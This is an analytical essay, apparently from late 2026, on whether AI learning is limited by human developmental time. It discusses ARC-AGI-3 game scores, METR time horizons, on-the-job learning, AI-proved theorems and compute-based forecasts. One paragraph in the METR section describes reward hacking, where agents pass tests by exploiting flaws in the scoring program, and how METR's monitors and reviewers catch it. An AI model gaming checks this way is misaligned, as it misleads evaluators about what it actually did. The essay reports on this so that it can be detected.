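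Before launch, ARC Prize's researchers expected action efficiency to keep separating humans from AI, because a machine able to finish a game would still have to explore much more than a person. The evidence they had then supported this. In a 2025 preview competition, the winning program learned which moves would change the screen and tried them in bulk to find a solution. It scored 12.58 per cent. ARC Prize reports that brute-force methods still waste moves, but that frontier models either fail to understand a game or, once they understand it, play about as efficiently as people.

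Another agent, built by outside researchers, followed the same pattern. In one run described in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026), it completed 143 of the 183 levels in the public games. On the typical completed level it used 23 per cent fewer moves than the human baseline, but it scored only 59.4 per cent, mainly because of the levels it did not complete. Comparisons limited to completed levels can make an agent look better than it is, since those levels may be the easy ones. This matters little for Astra, which completed almost everything.

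The reinforcement learning agent that Dubey and colleagues tested in 2018 needed about 1,300 times as many key presses as people did, whereas Astra needed about half as many moves as people. The games were different, and the 2018 agent started from random weights, so we can't attribute the whole change to better learning methods. But the comparison shows how much a model's training can reduce the experience it needs later. The totals in *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026), a study of people who thought aloud while playing the public games, work out to about 950 moves per game for successful players. If a game takes a person roughly that many moves, a model like Astra can learn it in a few hundred.

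Astra's notes give some idea of how it did this. It invented a compact code for each game to record where objects were, how long each movable part was, and which parts to extend or shorten and in what order. In a separate test, ARC Prize let Astra write and run programs. For a maze with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find routes, then added combat rules and a model of how the guards patrolled. It also wrote a program to check its predictions against what happened on the screen.

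Fjelland said computers could not learn about causes by intervening in the world. Astra did something close to this when it intervened in each game, compared the result with its prediction and revised its theory. Astra's performance also counts against the view of Luo, Li and Deng that language models lack core knowledge, because the designers built these games to depend on it. Astra may have acquired that knowledge differently from a child, but it could use it in games it had never seen.

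The Astra run that scored 99.9 per cent cost about $340 a game, whereas ARC Prize paid people about $18 for each game they solved. Better hardware and software may lower Astra's cost. The cost has no direct bearing on how much experience a learner needs, but it does limit where such learning is worth paying for.

### Scores since September

Other companies' models have also done well, so the result does not depend on one system. The table shows official scores on the private games, except where noted. The last three scores come from Faisal's report on the results ARC Prize published on 4 December.

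| Model | Date | Standard harness | Company's own memory management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | 38.3%, public games |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 81.2% | – |

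Fable 5.2 therefore gets most of the way with only its own notes. Smaller systems have also become good at the games. In ARC Prize's competition, where programs run offline on limited hardware, the winning team scored 72.56 per cent. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that reached 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard using a compressed version of an open model, one graphics card and nine hours of computing. Its agents tested ideas in short bursts of moves and kept files of confirmed rules, rejected theories and useful programs. Nobody trained the model on the test games, so it had to learn each one from the session and those files.

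### How far the result reaches

The games are much simpler than most unfamiliar situations. Their rules never change, the same move in the same position always has the same effect, and every level has a definite end. Once a player has worked out the rules, it can plan the remaining moves without trying them. ARC Prize itself says that the test does not represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world, and that Astra is not AGI. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, called Astra impressive because it builds explicit models of new environments. But in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he adds that nobody knows how robust this ability is, and he expects many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

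Marcus's point about robustness is the important one. In a new job, for example, success may take months to become visible, colleagues react to what the newcomer does, and part of the task is deciding what the goal should be. A game that a person finishes in eight minutes cannot test any of this. This limitation is a reason for caution about what Astra can do elsewhere, but it is not evidence that Astra would fail.

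The test also doesn't measure how much experience Astra or the human players needed to become good at learning new problems. Astra's developers had trained it on vast amounts of text and other data, and the adults in San Francisco had decades of experience. Pretraining may have given Astra many of the priors that make people quick, so it could have learned the games efficiently even if its training was very inefficient.

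Developers may also have trained their models on similar games. ARC Prize believes this happened with its earlier puzzles, intentionally or not. One sign was that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the right colour names for the numbers in an ARC puzzle, although nobody had told it which number meant which colour. A developer can have a model invent puzzles, solve them and train on the correct solutions, perhaps millions of times, until little in the test is new to the model.

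ARC-AGI-3 is better protected. Developers can see only the 25 public games, and the private ones are deliberately different and harder. Its official scores also exclude systems made specifically for the benchmark, but ARC Prize cannot inspect everything a company trains on. Scores rose from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent in the few months between the releases of Sol and Astra, which could reflect either a general advance or practice on similar games. Practice on the same kind of task certainly helps. One of Frieder's submissions used weights he had improved by reinforcement learning on recordings of his agents at work. On the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, a model of only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69 per cent on the public leaderboard.

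If Astra did practise on thousands of invented games, it would be less impressive as a general learner, and its score would be a poor guide to how it handles other kinds of novelty. But this would do little to support the developmental argument, because many copies of a model can play such games at once on computers, without a teacher. The people in the study also had earlier practice, since many of them must have played video games.

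A better check is a new kind of test that developers have not been able to prepare for. ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4, which is meant to test the invention of new ideas, in early 2027. Sceptics have some grounds for doubt, because models that did well at ARC-AGI-2 scored below 1 per cent on the ARC-AGI-3 games when they first appeared. If the best models again start near zero, their success at the games will look narrower than it does now. But models took about five years to do well at ARC-AGI-1 and less than six months at ARC-AGI-3, so a low first score would be weak evidence that ARC-AGI-4 will stay hard for long.

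### What the games refute

Astra learned new games in fewer moves than most adults who succeeded at them, though it had never lived among people or spent twenty years growing up. A supporter of the developmental argument could have held that only a long, socially supported upbringing lets a learner work out an unfamiliar situation from little experience. This result refutes that claim for small, closed situations.

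The supporter can reply that pretraining was Astra's upbringing. That may be a fair description, but accepting it means giving up the conclusion about timing. If a developer can provide an upbringing by processing stored text on thousands of chips, the twenty years are no longer a minimum. The developer also has to do this only once for each model, not once for each new task.

Bouchard's argument about changing conditions is also weaker than it was in 2025, because Astra learns during play and AlphaStar did not. Bouchard could still object that the games, unlike AlphaStar's human opponents, don't adapt to counter the player.

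These results don't refute the weak claim, because they don't suggest that models now learn as efficiently in training as people do. They also don't refute a claim about work in the physical world or among other people, since the games involve neither. Playing a game doesn't change Astra's weights, so what it learns lasts only as long as its session or its notes.

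## Long tasks and learning on the job

A person finishes an ARC-AGI-3 game in minutes, but most adult work takes much longer. The last of the five constraints is sustained work, which requires a worker to keep a long task on course and to get better at the job over months. AI agents have improved enormously at long tasks since 2023, and many sceptics now base their case on learning on the job.

### How METR measures a time horizon

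The usual measure of AI performance on long tasks comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defined a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model has a 50 per cent chance of completing.

METR starts by timing professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, who have about five years' experience on average, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents and try to finish quickly. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so an attempt that someone abandons doesn't affect it. If three people finish in 60, 90 and 160 minutes, the length is the cube root of 60 × 90 × 160, or about 95 minutes.

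Each agent then attempts every task six times. METR fits a logistic curve, which is shaped like a stretched S, to show how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. One way to write it is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(s × log₂(t/h)))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the horizon and s is how steeply success falls with each doubling of t. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero and p is one half.

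On METR's first set of tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. The table shows what the curve would predict for GPT-5 if s were 0.6, a value chosen for illustration.

| Human time for the task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 9 minutes | 92% |
| 34 minutes | 77% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 9 hours | 23% |
| 37 hours | 8% |

The same curve gives an 80 per cent horizon of about 28 minutes, so someone who needs reliable work can delegate only tasks much shorter than the headline figure.

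The curve also doesn't show how widely success rates differ between tasks of similar length. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had results that varied between attempts on the rest.

METR does not count a set of small, separate jobs as a long task. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could share them. A typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. Long tasks therefore involve some of the sequential experience that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought would hold machines back. The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not agents, which usually finish several times faster.

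### From two seconds to a working week

The table gives the horizons of some leading models. The figure for GPT-2 comes from *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks*, and the figures for GPT-4 through Claude Opus 4.5 come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | – |
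| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week | – |

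The Opus 4.6 estimate is from Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The last row is from Faisal (2026), *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, which credits it to the news site The Information.

METR found that the horizon doubled every 196 days from 2019, but every 131 days from 2023 (with an interval of 107 to 161 days) and every 89 days from 2024. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November, and Faisal gives the new doubling time as 3.6 months, or about 110 days. The table gives a similar pace. Going from 3.5 minutes to a forty-hour week is an increase of about 690 times, or 9.4 doublings in the 42 months between GPT-4 and Astra, which is one every four and a half months.

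The rate of growth is more certain than any single horizon. When METR changed its tasks in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent and those for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. But a systematic error in those times as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

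METR ignores failed human attempts, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. Accounting for them raises the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. The doubling time could also be wrong if stronger people attempted the harder tasks. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check this.

### How far to trust the long readings

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it was using in May 2026. That set had 228 tasks, of which only 31 would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the times for the rest. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already called the set nearly saturated, meaning the best models could do most of it. This is why the interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide. The November update added much longer tasks, but their human times are also mostly estimates, so "a working week"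 is a rough figure.

The tasks are also a narrow selection. Nearly all are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can score the result. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all valuable work. Agents did worse on messier tasks in the original study, and Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that no model in that study succeeded on more than 30 per cent of the messier half. METR later found that performance drops substantially when someone judges the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests on it.

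METR writes its tasks so that a person with no background on the project can do them, and it compares the time that person takes to that of a new hire or a freelancer. When Kwa and colleagues compared outside contractors with the people who maintained METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long on the same issues. The sample was small, but at that rate a task that takes a newcomer forty hours would take an insider about two to eight.

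An agent can sometimes pass a test without doing the task, for instance by finding a flaw in the program that scores it. Researchers call this reward hacking. METR uses language models and keyword searches to find suspicious runs, then human reviewers examine them and correct their scores. METR has also rewritten or removed tasks that were easy to cheat on. Because there are so few long tasks, a handful of these decisions can noticeably change a strong model's measured time horizon.

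### Why a horizon is not an age

METR measures a model's horizon by how long tasks take an experienced adult, so a horizon that grows from minutes to a week does not mean the model has reached the level of, say, a ten-year-old. A ten-year-old would fail almost every task on METR's list, even if given a year. GPT-4's horizon of 3.5 minutes did not make it comparable to a toddler, since toddlers cannot write code.

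Children's abilities develop roughly together, so someone who knows that a girl is ten can make a fair guess at how well she reads, runs, argues and ties her shoes. No one can make a similar guess about a model's other abilities from its horizon on software tasks, because those abilities may be far ahead or far behind.

The same proportional increase in time horizon can be much harder to achieve at some lengths than at others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) refitted the results of 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Among tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly any harder for the systems. Extending a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

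The twenty years of human development measure how much experience a learner needs before starting a task, and a model's time horizon contains no information about that. Comparing the two can therefore produce badly wrong forecasts. Twenty years of full-time work is about 40,000 hours, a thousand times a working week. At 3.6 months per doubling, models would go from week-long tasks to twenty-year tasks in three years, and someone could conclude that AI will complete its upbringing in 2029. That would confuse a childhood with a huge project that takes an adult twenty years.

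The trend does bear on one version of the developmental argument, the claim that only a long upbringing teaches a learner to stay with a task. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the announcement of the original paper, noted that agents had more trouble stringing many steps together than completing single steps. One would expect this weakness in a system with knowledge but no upbringing. Ordinary training has since greatly reduced it, at least for software.

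### Work that someone would pay for

AI looks less capable in tests of real jobs than in METR's horizons. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (April 2026) cited findings that AI still failed at more than 95 per cent of remote freelance projects. Late in 2026, Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work, an experiment that Hong (2026) describes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None of the models, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard it expects of an employee.

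Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's November update found something similar in research. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. They have improved at designing tests, however, from a year earlier, when every model was "clearly below the bar", and Claude Opus 5.5 is now "borderline above the bar".

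OpenAI has published results from inside the company. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A November follow-up, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), examined where agents still did badly. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents completed, without help, 46 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex programming tasks related to running models. Agents can therefore complete some tasks that last days but fail at most tasks of one shorter kind.

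Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses such data to argue that METR's trend is badly misleading about real work. Naam compares the task length at which agents succeed 80 per cent of the time inside two companies with the length METR's trend predicts for the same models. The predictions are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. Faisal's summary gives the actual task lengths as about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google.

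The 16-minute horizon is so short partly because it uses an 80 per cent threshold. If one in five of the tasks that employees give an agent is impossible or too vague for anyone to do, the agent can reach 80 per cent only by completing all the others. Naam acknowledges the objection about impossible tasks in an addendum. If OpenAI's two results, 80 per cent at 16 minutes and 46 per cent at two to four hours, lie on one logistic curve, the 50 per cent horizon is a little over two hours, which is still far short of a working week.

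Context could explain much of the remaining difference. If OpenAI's researchers judge the length of a task by how long it would take them, a task they call two hours long may take a newcomer ten to thirty-six. This is a rough calculation from a small sample of METR's contractors, and the tasks differ in other ways. But it suggests that METR and OpenAI may be describing much the same ability, and that a good part of an employee's advantage comes from knowing the workplace.

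### The mathematics of 2026

In mathematics, AI systems have done research that people can normally do only after decades of training. A mathematician usually reaches the research frontier after about twenty years of growing up and several more of specialised study, and few ever solve a famous problem. In 2026 AI systems solved many famous problems. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson describes two of the most important results in *The Mathocalypse* and *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. One is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well an efficient program can approximate the answers to hard problems. The other is a proof that VP and VNP are different, a question that had been open since the late 1970s and is an algebraic analogue of P versus NP.

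The Unique Games proof introduces a completely new construction, according to Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years. That makes it a clear counterexample to Bouchard's claim about new ideas.

The successes were selected from many attempts. On 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* reports that the model had been given about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so it made headway on about one in eleven. That rate is remarkable for open research problems, but an employer would not keep someone who succeeded at one assignment in eleven unless checking the work took almost no effort.

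In mathematics, checking an answer often takes almost no effort. A program can verify every step of a proof written in a language such as Lean, and the Xena Project, which promotes such checking, found that about 45 per cent of OpenAI's papers came with code for it. During training, automatic checking supplies the reward for reinforcement learning without a teacher. Afterwards, it lets people discard the failures. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that recent acceleration in AI was concentrated in programming and mathematics, and notes that work in both can be checked automatically.

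A sceptic can fairly answer that most jobs have no such checker, and the tests of paid work support that. But the proofs refute the claim that only a long human upbringing can prepare a mind for original research. The difference between mathematics and, say, managing a team is how easily one can verify success, which has nothing to do with the length of a person's childhood.

### What employees learn in their first months

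Patel gave the best-known version of the argument about learning on the job in June 2025, in the essay *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*. He had spent over a hundred hours trying to get language models to help with podcast tasks such as rewriting transcripts and choosing clips. The models were moderately good from the start but never got better. In his view, people are useful mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small improvements as they practise, and less because of their raw intelligence.

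A manager can correct a human assistant in passing and the correction lasts, but the user of a model can only rewrite its instructions. Patel compares this to a saxophone teacher who sends a pupil away at the first wrong note, writes down what went wrong and gives the notes to the next pupil, who has never touched the instrument. No set of notes would enable that pupil to play well. Like Dreyfus's argument, Patel's is about tacit knowledge, but his complaint is about how people use trained models, not whether machines can have such knowledge.

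Patel inferred that if AI progress stopped in 2025, existing models would replace less than a quarter of white-collar employment. He thought models would eventually learn on the job, and that change would then be very fast because copies doing every kind of work could pool what they learned. He has since moved his forecast earlier.

This claim is much weaker than the developmental argument, although people often conflate the two. An employee's first months on the job are a separate and far shorter period of learning that follows twenty years of growing up. Suppose each AI worker did need six months in a particular office, in real time and among colleagues. That would delay its work there by six months rather than twenty years, and the next AI worker in the same office could start as a copy of the trained one.

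### Substitutes for learning on the job

The simplest substitute is a long session, in which the model keeps everything it has seen in its context window. At Patel's rate of 2,000 words an hour, an employee who works forty hours a week hears and reads about two million words in six months, or 2.7 million tokens at about 1.3 tokens a word. Several commercial models can take in a million tokens at once, so six months of office language is nearly three times what they can hold. The gap is surprisingly small, but the estimate leaves out screens, documents the employee only skims, and the agent's own reasoning. A long record also takes a lot of computation to process, and models can miss things in it.

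Compaction, which helped OpenAI's models in the ARC-AGI-3 games, makes room for a longer session by summarising earlier work, but the summary has to be written before it is clear what will matter later. Patel describes a coding agent that undid an optimisation they had worked out together, because the summary had left out the reason for it.

An agent can also write notes to itself in files that outlast the session, just as people write handover documents, and a good one saves a new colleague weeks. Notes work well for facts, such as which client dislikes phone calls, and for procedures one can spell out, but less well for a sense of which drafts the editor will like. With retrieval, the agent keeps the entire record and searches it when needed, so nobody has to decide in advance what to write down. But the agent has to suspect that something relevant exists before it searches. An employee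 who was present when a project failed will feel uneasy at the first sign of the same mistake, without looking anything up.

Only retraining changes the model's weights. Its main danger is catastrophic forgetting, where training on new material damages older abilities because both depend on the same weights. To limit this, a developer can mix old examples in with the new ones, train a small add-on while the original weights stay fixed, or change only the weights most closely tied to the new material.

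Developers also retrain on a larger scale whenever they release a new model. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5. If users allow it, lessons from many of their sessions can go into the next version, and every copy then has them. No human profession passes on experience so widely or so quickly. But confidential facts about one company should not end up in a model that its competitors use, so this method works better for general skills than for the private context that makes a particular employee valuable.

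### Do agents keep what they learn?

Keeping notes can greatly improve a model's performance on repetitive work. *Dynamic Cheatsheet* (Suzgun and colleagues, 2025) let a model keep a file of useful strategies as it worked through a series of problems. On a puzzle where the player combines four numbers to make 24, GPT-4o's success rate rose from about 10 per cent to 99 per cent. The model found that a short program solves the puzzle, saved it and reused it, as a person who discovered the trick would. One note was enough because the puzzles were all alike.

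Keeping notes useful as they accumulate is harder. In *Agentic Context Engineering*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied a model that repeatedly rewrote its own notes. When the notes had grown to 18,282 tokens, the model scored 66.7 per cent. The next rewrite cut them to 122 tokens, and the score fell to 57.1 per cent, below the 63.7 per cent it scored without notes. Their remedy was to add and edit separate entries instead of rewriting the whole file, which improved results on agent tasks by 10.6 per cent on average. The model had improved with experience and then lost the gain, which is the problem Patel complained about, but changing how the notes were updated largely prevented it.

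Forgetting in the weights can be just as severe. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) taught a model new facts and then measured how well it still answered general-knowledge questions. Its score fell by 89 per cent after ordinary retraining of all the weights, and by 71 per cent when they used the common method of training only a small add-on. They then tried a model with a large bank of memory slots and updated only the slots that the new facts activated much more than other text did. This model learned the new facts equally well, and its score on the general-knowledge questions fell by 11 per cent.

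Experiments from 2026 support the same conclusion, though none lasted as long as a job. BabyCL had to rehearse stored examples as it went through a child's recordings, and GPT-6 Astra did much better at the ARC-AGI-3 games when it could keep its own reasoning. One version of Frieder's agents for those games combined notes with retrained weights.

Sceptics now accept that a model can improve during a task and carry some of the improvement forward, but they doubt that the improvement keeps accumulating across months of varied work, when the lessons are vague and feedback is rare. A short experiment on similar problems provides little evidence about this. A better experiment would give an agent and a new employee the same job for six months and compare how much each improved between the first month and the last, as well as how good their work was at the end. If the agent started ahead but didn't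 improve, the result would support Patel's 2025 argument, even if the agent outperformed the employee throughout.

Such a test should also replace the agent halfway through with a fresh copy that has only its notes and files. If the copy performed as well, the learning would be in the records, and a company could give them to any number of agents. If the copy had to start again, each new agent would need the same months of experience, unless developers could put that experience into the weights.

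## What the record teaches about forecasting from human development

A forecaster who uses the length of childhood to predict when AI will arrive is predicting a new case from an old one, which is often a good idea. In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky advised planners to look at how similar projects had turned out before considering the details of their own. Kahneman later illustrated the advice with a textbook he had helped write for Israeli schools. The team, including an expert on curricula, expected to finish in about two years. But when Kahneman asked the expert about comparable teams, he recalled that about 40 per cent had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. Their own book took eight years.

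Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, turned the advice into a procedure called reference-class forecasting. The forecaster collects past cases of the same kind, works out how widely their results varied, and decides where the new case probably falls in that range. Under Flyvbjerg's 2004 guidance for the British government, a railway planner who would accept an even chance of overspending should add 40 per cent to the estimated cost, and one who would accept only a one-in-five chance should add 57 per cent.

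### What one case can tell a forecaster

Those percentages come from the variation among past railways, and a single case has no variation. If a new case and *n* earlier ones come from the same distribution, and the forecaster knows nothing else about the new one, each is equally likely to be the shortest. The new case therefore has a 1/(*n* + 1) chance of being the shortest, which is about 2 per cent with fifty earlier cases and 50 per cent with one. So even if people and machines belonged to the same class, the twenty years a human takes would leave an even chance that the next general learner needs less time, with no indication of how much less.

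Human development provides roughly one data point for forecasting AI progress, because the billions of people who have grown up all inherited much the same programme of development.

Some forecasters have looked for reference classes with more members. Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, described using two in an interview with Filan (2021). One compares human inventions with their natural counterparts, such as cameras with eyes. The other compares how much training models and people need for the same task, and models had always needed more. Both classes contain real variation, but they support an estimate of how inefficient a machine might be rather than a number of years.

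### The same childhood, counted as computation

Forecasters have used human development to argue for both later and earlier dates for AI. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders treated it as a fixed length of time. They reasoned from the example of soufflés that have to bake one after another, and added thirty years to the date of the right algorithm. Others have treated it as an amount of computation, which faster chips, or more of them, can finish sooner.

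In the 1990s Marvin Minsky, Ray Kurzweil and others estimated how powerful a computer would have to be to match the brain, and expected AGI once such a computer became cheap. Cotra told Filan that these forecasts tended to fall between 2010 and 2030. She thought they were too early, because someone with a powerful enough computer still has to find the right program. Her 2020 draft report, *Forecasting Transformative AI from Biological Anchors*, tried to estimate how much computation that search would take. It defined transformative AI as AI that makes the economy grow ten times faster, doubling every two and a half years instead of every 25.

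One of her estimates, the lifetime anchor, is the computation a brain performs while growing up. The central assumption is that each connection in the brain fires about once a second, and that each firing is worth one to ten arithmetic operations. This comes to about 10^15 operations a second for the whole brain. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so

10^15 operations a second × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 operations

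This calculation also uses the thirty years, but only as a multiplier. Byrnes (2021), in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, reports Cotra's estimate that 10^24 operations would have cost about $10 million in 2019. He adds that thirty years of experience would take about 140 days if the work could be parallelized to the same degree as an AlphaStar training run.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave a far higher estimate for the brain, 10^20 to 10^21 operations a second. They used it to estimate the cost of running a machine, not of training one, but multiplying it by the same 10^9 seconds gives 10^29 to 10^30 operations. An early critic of their paper objected that, by this standard, GPT-3 should have behaved like a brain with about a thousand neurons.

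Epoch AI estimates that the largest training run it knew of in 2026, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 operations. The table compares this with the two lifetime figures and other estimates from Cotra's report, as summarised by Epoch AI.

| Estimate | Operations | Compared with Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's lifetime anchor, unadjusted | 10^24 | 500 times less |
| Cotra's lifetime anchor, adjusted | 10^27 to 10^28 | 2 to 20 times more |
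| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's brain over thirty years | 10^29 to 10^30 | 200 to 2,000 times more |
| Cotra's neural network anchors | 10^32 to 10^37 | 200,000 to 20 billion times more |
| Cotra's evolution anchor | 10^41 | 200 trillion times more |

For the neural network anchors, Cotra assumed a model of roughly the brain's size and extrapolated from existing models how much data it would need. The range is wide because the amount of data depends on how long the model has to act before it gets feedback on whether it succeeded. A language model gets feedback after every word, while a model playing StarCraft may get none until the game ends ten minutes later. The evolution anchor counts the computation in the nervous systems of all our ancestors back to the first neurons.

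The two lifetime figures differ by a factor of up to a million. According to Epoch AI, the computation in the largest training runs for language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and at that rate the difference moves the forecast date by less than nine years. Measuring the same childhood in calendar time adds thirty years to the forecast.

### After developers passed the lower figure

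Google's PaLM, released in 2022, was trained with about 2.5 × 10^24 operations, more than the unadjusted lifetime anchor. It did not have general agency, and even GPT-4, a year later, had a time horizon of only a few minutes. So a lifetime's worth of computation was not enough to produce general agency with the methods of the time.

Cotra had expected this. She multiplied the anchor by about 1,000 to allow for machines being less efficient than brains, which raised her median estimate to about 10^27. She then ruled out very low values, which raised the median to about 10^28. Even then, she gave the lifetime anchor only 5 per cent of the weight in her forecast, against 65 per cent for the neural network anchors. Her main reason was that no known method learned as efficiently as a child. She was not convinced by the argument that a good curriculum would let a machine learn the basics quickly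 and then teach itself.

She also used the market as evidence. If $1 million of computation had been enough to produce transformative AI in 2020, she argued, somebody would almost certainly have done it already. If it had taken $30 billion, she was unsure whether anyone would have.

Byrnes disputes most of this because he assumes that the brain uses an undiscovered learning algorithm. If so, no company could have bought the result, however cheap computation was. He also thinks that multiplying by 1,000 counts the inefficiency of machines twice. The figure of 10^15 is already the computation needed to imitate a brain on computer chips, which would use about 10,000 times as much power as the brain does. Once people understood the algorithm, he argues, they could run it directly with much less computation, just as a laptop multiplies two numbers far faster than it could simulate a pocket calculator's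 circuits doing so.

PaLM does not settle that dispute, since it did not use the algorithm Byrnes has in mind, but it does show that the quantity alone was insufficient. In a comment under an essay by Patel (2025), the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt put a human lifetime at about 3 × 10^23 operations and expected training runs of 10^27 soon, equal to about 3,300 lifetimes. He argued that if a machine could learn as much from each example as a person does, for the same computation, a run of that size would produce something vastly superhuman. Since large runs have not, current methods must either learn less from each example or use more computation on it.

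The adjusted anchor is harder to judge because Cotra's figures assumed 2020 algorithms, and later algorithms get more from each operation. Grok 4's training fell short of the anchor in raw operations. But if algorithms became three times as efficient each year, as one estimate suggests, that training was equivalent to about 10^29 operations with 2020 algorithms, ten times the adjusted median. Transformative AI by Cotra's definition had not arrived by the end of 2026, which is further evidence that she was right to give this anchor little weight.

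Her factor of 1,000 also helps clarify the weak claim. Inefficient learning can delay AI by making training more expensive. But when training runs grow fivefold a year, they grow by a factor of 1,000 in a little over four years, provided the data are available.

### The growth rate mattered more than the brain

Cotra's overall forecast had a median of about 2050, with roughly an 8 per cent chance before 2030. In 2022 she moved her median to 2040, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 retrospective on her report. The retrospective concludes that the report's premises held up well, since AI did improve mainly because developers used more computation, but that a median in the 2050s no longer looks plausible.

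The largest error was in how fast algorithms would improve. Cotra relied mostly on one study of image recognition, in which the computation needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months. She assumed a slower pace because she suspected that a narrow, well-defined task was easier to improve on than a transformative one. She warned readers that she had done very little research on this part. Later measurements suggested that algorithms for leading models improved threefold a year, compared with the roughly 30 per cent she had assumed.

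Combined with spending and chip prices, this meant that effective computation, which adjusts for better algorithms, grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold. After five years, the gap is a factor of about 230. A goal twelve orders of magnitude away would take 22 years to reach at the expected rate and 12 at the measured one.

The essay adds that removing every anchor except the one based on a human brain with a horizon of hours to days would have barely changed the forecast. The biology that critics argued about most therefore had little effect on the date. The forecaster Marius Hobbhahn had criticised the report for using single values for the growth rates, which made its range of dates too narrow. Treating those rates as uncertain would have given the early dates a probability of more than 8 per cent.

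John Crox put the measured growth rates into an updated version of the model, and the median moved to 2030. The essay takes this as a sign that the method was sound, because 2030 fits current opinion. That is weak support, since current opinion may be wrong too.

### Ten steps to 0.4 per cent

Forecasts for 2032 and 2043 cannot be checked yet, so the absence of AGI in December 2026 supports neither side. People can already judge the reasoning, though. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders multiplied the probabilities of their ten events to get a 0.4 per cent chance of AGI by 2043.

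| Event by 2043 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| A way to learn faster than people do | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs below $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, capable robots | 60% | 2.3% |
| Enough chips and electricity | 46% | 1.1% |
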